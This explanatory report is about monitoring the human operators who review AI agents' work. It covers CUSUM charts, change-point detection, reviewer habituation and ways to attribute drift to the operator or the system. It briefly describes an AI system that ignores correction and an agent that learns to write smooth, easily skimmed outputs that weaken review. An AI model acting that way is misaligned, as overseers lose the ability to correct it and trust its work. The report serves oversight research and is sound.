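An operator who receives more subtle faults will miss more of them, even if their skill hasn't declined. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) corrects for this problem in heart surgery, where patients' risk of death ranged from 2.5% to 86%. The method keeps a running score in which a death counts for more the less likely it was for that patient. When the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with the lowest risk adds 0.67 to the score, and survival subtracts 0.02. For one group of high-risk patients, a death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

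They applied it to almost 7,000 operations at one British centre. On the unadjusted chart, trainee surgeons appeared unusually good and one experienced surgeon unusually bad. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had operated on easier patients and the experienced surgeon on harder ones. At the alarm level they chose, a false alarm would occur about once every 9,600 patients, or every nine years at that centre. Detecting a doubling of the odds would take 215 patients on average.

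For planted errors, the analyst can estimate how often operators normally miss each kind of fault. In the CUSUM above, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50% makes the odds of a miss four times as high. Applying the same fourfold increase to easier and harder faults gives these scores:

| Kind of fault | Normal miss rate | A miss adds | A catch subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 2% | 1.33 | 0.06 |
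| Moderate | 20% | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Subtle | 60% | 0.36 | 1.03 |

Two blatant faults missed in a row are enough to pass 2.5, but it takes eight subtle ones.

The analyst still has to recalculate the false-alarm interval when the mix of cases changes. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that a changing mix of patients considerably affected the number of false alarms, even with risk adjustment. An alarm level set when most faults are subtle may therefore be wrong if blatant faults become more common.

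### Change points and a gradual rise in approvals

CUSUM detects a decline as results arrive, whereas change-point methods search an existing record to find when behaviour changed. The analyst splits the record at each possible date in turn, fits a separate rate to each side, and picks the split that fits best. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst accepts a change only if the improvement exceeds a penalty. The PELT algorithm does this efficiently for any number of changes.

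The date of a change can help find its cause, for example if approvals jumped in the week of a model update. But a change-point method needs enough results from after the change, and standard versions model the record as flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. If an operator gradually becomes less careful, the dates these methods find may mean little.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for such a decline among people reviewing code written by AI agents. They analysed 11,429 reviews on the code-sharing site GitHub between January and July 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten proposed changes from agents. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, the rate rose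 from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the latest. A straight line described the rise better than the sudden shifts that PELT fits.

The researchers call this habituation, meaning that reviewers grow used to the agents and check less. They found no consistent trend in approvals of human-written code in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers probably had not become more lenient towards everyone. But they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, and they had no data on defects found after approval. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. The rise in approvals therefore does not establish that operator control weakened.

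Yu and colleagues also show how hard it is to detect a change in reviewers from their written comments. The variety of words, the amount of technical detail and two other standard measures stayed flat as reviewers gained experience. The team then tested for Granger causality by dividing each reviewer's history into 50 stages and comparing changes in approvals with changes in the comments. Changes in approvals helped to predict later changes in technical detail at all four delays tested. Changes in technical detail helped to predict later changes in approvals at only one delay, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

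This is evidence against using the wording of comments as an early warning. It doesn't show that approving more code makes people write differently, because the stages pool different people at different dates. Another change that usually comes with experience, such as moving to larger tasks, could affect approvals first and comments later.

Yu and colleagues had more success with text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Their detector took five consecutive comments from one person and classified whether they came from the later half of that person's comments. Its F1 score, which combines the share of "late" answers that were right with the share of late groups found, was 0.74, but always answering "late" would have scored 0.71. The detector recognised 88% of the late groups and only about 38% of the early ones, so as an alarm it would have gone off for most early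 groups.

The detector also learned to recognise whether comments were written late, rather than whether the reviewer had become careless. A reviewer who moved from fixing the login page to speeding up the database would write different comments while checking just as carefully. Before using such a detector as an alarm, an organisation would have to show that it predicts missed faults.

### Finding out who or what changed

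Any of these methods can detect a change without identifying its source. When scores fall, either the product has become worse or the model that scores it has become stricter, and Li's study offers one way to tell which. Li has the scoring model regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already rated. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so a shift in their scores must come from the scoring model.

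The checks have to be frequent enough. In one set of simulations, Li made the scoring model harsher. With 200 fixed items and a check after every fifth output, the method correctly attributed the change to the scoring model in all 60 runs. With 50 items and a check after every twentieth output, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product alarm went off long before the fixed items had provided enough evidence.

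Planted errors can similarly test a human reviewer, but people remember errors they have seen, so the tester needs new ones of comparable difficulty. If an organisation tests the agent's outputs every day but the operator only twice a month, it may mistake a change in the operator for a change in the agent.

In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the source directly from a log. They introduced one deviation into each of 1,918 records of a simulated robot doing household tasks. For example, they moved an object the robot needed, made the robot repeat an action, added a rule that locked the fridge, or had a scripted human take over for a few steps. They then trained models to identify which part of the system had deviated, when, by what mechanism, and whether the human, the AI agent, the automation or the layer of rules was responsible.

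At first the models found the exact starting step in 98% of cases, but only because one field in the log recorded the artificial change. After the researchers removed that field, the best models scored about 0.76 for the affected part, 0.87 for the responsible party and 0.5 for the mechanism, where 1 is perfect. The best model at timing came within one step of the start in about half of cases and was off by four steps on average.

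The score for identifying the responsible party is probably too high, because the models could still see a field listing who had acted at each step. This field normally listed the automated controller, but at the deviation it could list the human, the AI agent or another party, which may have revealed the answer. Removing the other field hardly changed this score. Zuniga and colleagues also warn that their deviations are cleaner than real ones.

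A more basic problem for operator control is that the human deviation in TRACE is a takeover, which appears explicitly in the log. A reviewer who stops reading but keeps clicking "accept" leaves no such event. TRACE is useful for developing methods, but it provides no evidence that a model could recognise that reviewer.

### A control score that counts words

A July 2026 proposal tries to avoid these problems by calculating control directly from the conversation. Kaluzhsky and Efirov (2026), in *Semantic Drift and the Stability of Operator Control*, define an "operator control stability coefficient":

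K = operator's share of the text × (1 − 0.12 × ln(C/12,000 + 1) − 0.08 × H)

The operator's share is the fraction of that step's tokens that the operator wrote, with the model's hidden reasoning counted in the total. C is the number of tokens already in the session, and H measures how widely the model spreads its attention. The paper treats a value below 0.35 as a loss of control.

The bracketed term can't exceed 1, so the score can stay above 0.35 only if the operator writes at least 35% of the text. An operator who types "stop, restore the backup" and is obeyed immediately would score close to zero if the agent had just written 2,000 words, while an operator who writes long instructions that the agent ignores could score well. The score also falls as a session gets longer, whether or not the agent still follows instructions.

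The evidence comes from a single two-month project in which an operator and a model wrote a 14-chapter book. K fell from 0.45 in the first chapter to 0.03 in the last, while the operator's input fell from 5,800 tokens to 700 and the model's output tripled. Those changes in length would have produced a steep fall in K however well the model had behaved. K also fell in a comparison where the operator always wrote 5,000 tokens. Kaluzhsky and Efirov take this as evidence that the model's resistance was the main cause, but growing output and a longer session lower K by definition.

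Some figures in the paper's table don't match its text or formula. According to the text, a separate measure of similarity to the operator's plan fell below 0.35 at chapter 4, but the table gives 0.42. For chapter 2, the formula gives a K of at most 0.36, but the table gives 0.38. Long sessions may well weaken an operator's control, but a better test would be to send the same objection early and late in a session and compare how often it works.

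### Four measures read together

No single measure in an operator's record identifies the cause of a change, but a combination can narrow it down:

| Likely cause | Approval rate | Planted errors caught | Objections that work | Errors in finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | Rises | Steady | Steady | Fall |
| Tired reviewer | Rises during a shift | Fall during a shift, recover after rest | Steady | Rise, mostly late in shifts |
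| Deferential reviewer | Rises at all hours | Fall, most where the system vouches for the faulty output | Steady | Rise where the system is wrong |
| System that ignores correction | Steady at first, may rise if operators give up | Steady | Fall | Rise |

The last column needs an audit by people who don't know what the operator decided. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording how serious each defect is, what kind of review the output received and how long the defect took to find. The delay matters because last month's work will look better than last year's if its defects haven't been found yet. A rise in defects alone doesn't show whether the review has weakened or the system's work has become harder to check.

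Two causes can occur together and partly hide each other. Suppose a model update reduces the share of bad outputs from 2% to 0.5%, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a fault, starts catching only 50% of bad outputs instead of 80%. The share of all outputs that are bad and missed by the reviewer falls from 0.4% to 0.25%, so the finished work improves while operator control weakens. If a later update brings bad outputs back to 2% and the reviewer still catches only half, the missed share rises to 1%, 2.5 times the original. An organisation that checked only the finished work would not discover the weaker review until then.

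### What an alarm justifies

Most alarms about individual operators may be false even when the method works as designed. The team of 20 operators, each given ten planted errors a month, takes 2,400 tests a year. With the alarm threshold at 2.5, those tests produce about 26 false alarms. If two operators really decline that year, more than nine in ten alarms will concern someone whose catch rate hasn't changed.

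A retest removes most of these false alarms. Suppose everyone who sets off the alarm gets 20 new planted errors, spread over several days and times of day, and the organisation treats 12 or fewer catches as confirming the alarm. An operator who still catches 80% has a 3% chance of scoring that low, while one who has fallen to 50% has an 87% chance. About one of the 26 false alarms would be confirmed, along with most of the real ones. The original results should not count towards the retest, because the organisation selected the operators for having done badly on them.

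The organisation also needs to protect the work during the retest. A second reviewer can recheck a sample of the operator's recent approvals without seeing the first decision or the system's own assessment. The organisation can pause actions where faults could do serious damage, or require a second approval for them. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that switching off an AI checker can remove a safeguard, and recommend verifying the fallback in advance. The same applies to taking an operator off a task, because their replacement may know less about it.

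The investigation should begin with the records. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* describes a procedure used in Queensland, Australia, when a hospital's death rate looks high. Investigators first check for errors in the data, and work towards examining the quality of care only if the earlier steps justify it. An investigation of an operator would first check whether the software still labels automatic approvals correctly and whether the latest planted errors were harder than usual. It would then examine changes in the agent, the interface and the workload, and finally the operator's own performance.

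Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent expert examine the deaths behind a signal. The chart can show that there were more deaths than expected, but not why. The expert may find a risk that the model left out, or a fault in someone else's part of the patient's care. Similarly, an operator's missed faults may come from a summary screen that cut off the dangerous part of each command.

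### Surveillance and gaming the measures

Charting only the team's average would reduce the workplace surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, but if one of ten operators' rates fell from 80% to 50%, the team's rate would fall by just 3 points. If the task is dangerous enough to need individual records, the organisation can limit what it collects by using planted errors, which directly test whether an operator notices faults without recording their keystrokes or eye movements. Operators should be able to see and challenge their own results. Before it starts, the organisation should decide who else can see the results, how long it will keep them, and that it will not use them to set pay.

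An operator judged only on planted errors can catch more of them by rejecting more of everything. For example, a reviewer might catch 80% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. Lowering the threshold for rejection enough to catch 90% of bad outputs would double the wrong rejections to 20%, and the reviewer would be no better at telling bad from good. A second CUSUM that tracks wrongly rejected good outputs would detect the increase.

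Risk adjustment gives people another way to make their results look better. Steiner and colleagues point out that surgeons who help rate their patients' risk could exaggerate it, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. An operator who rates the difficulty of their own cases could do the same, so someone else should rate the cases.

The system can also learn to satisfy the measure. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a developer trains an agent on operators' approvals. If tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would further weaken the next review. They suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its operator shows signs of fatigue. Developers can also exclude from training any approvals given while the operator was missing planted errors,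 or use only approvals that an independent audit has confirmed.
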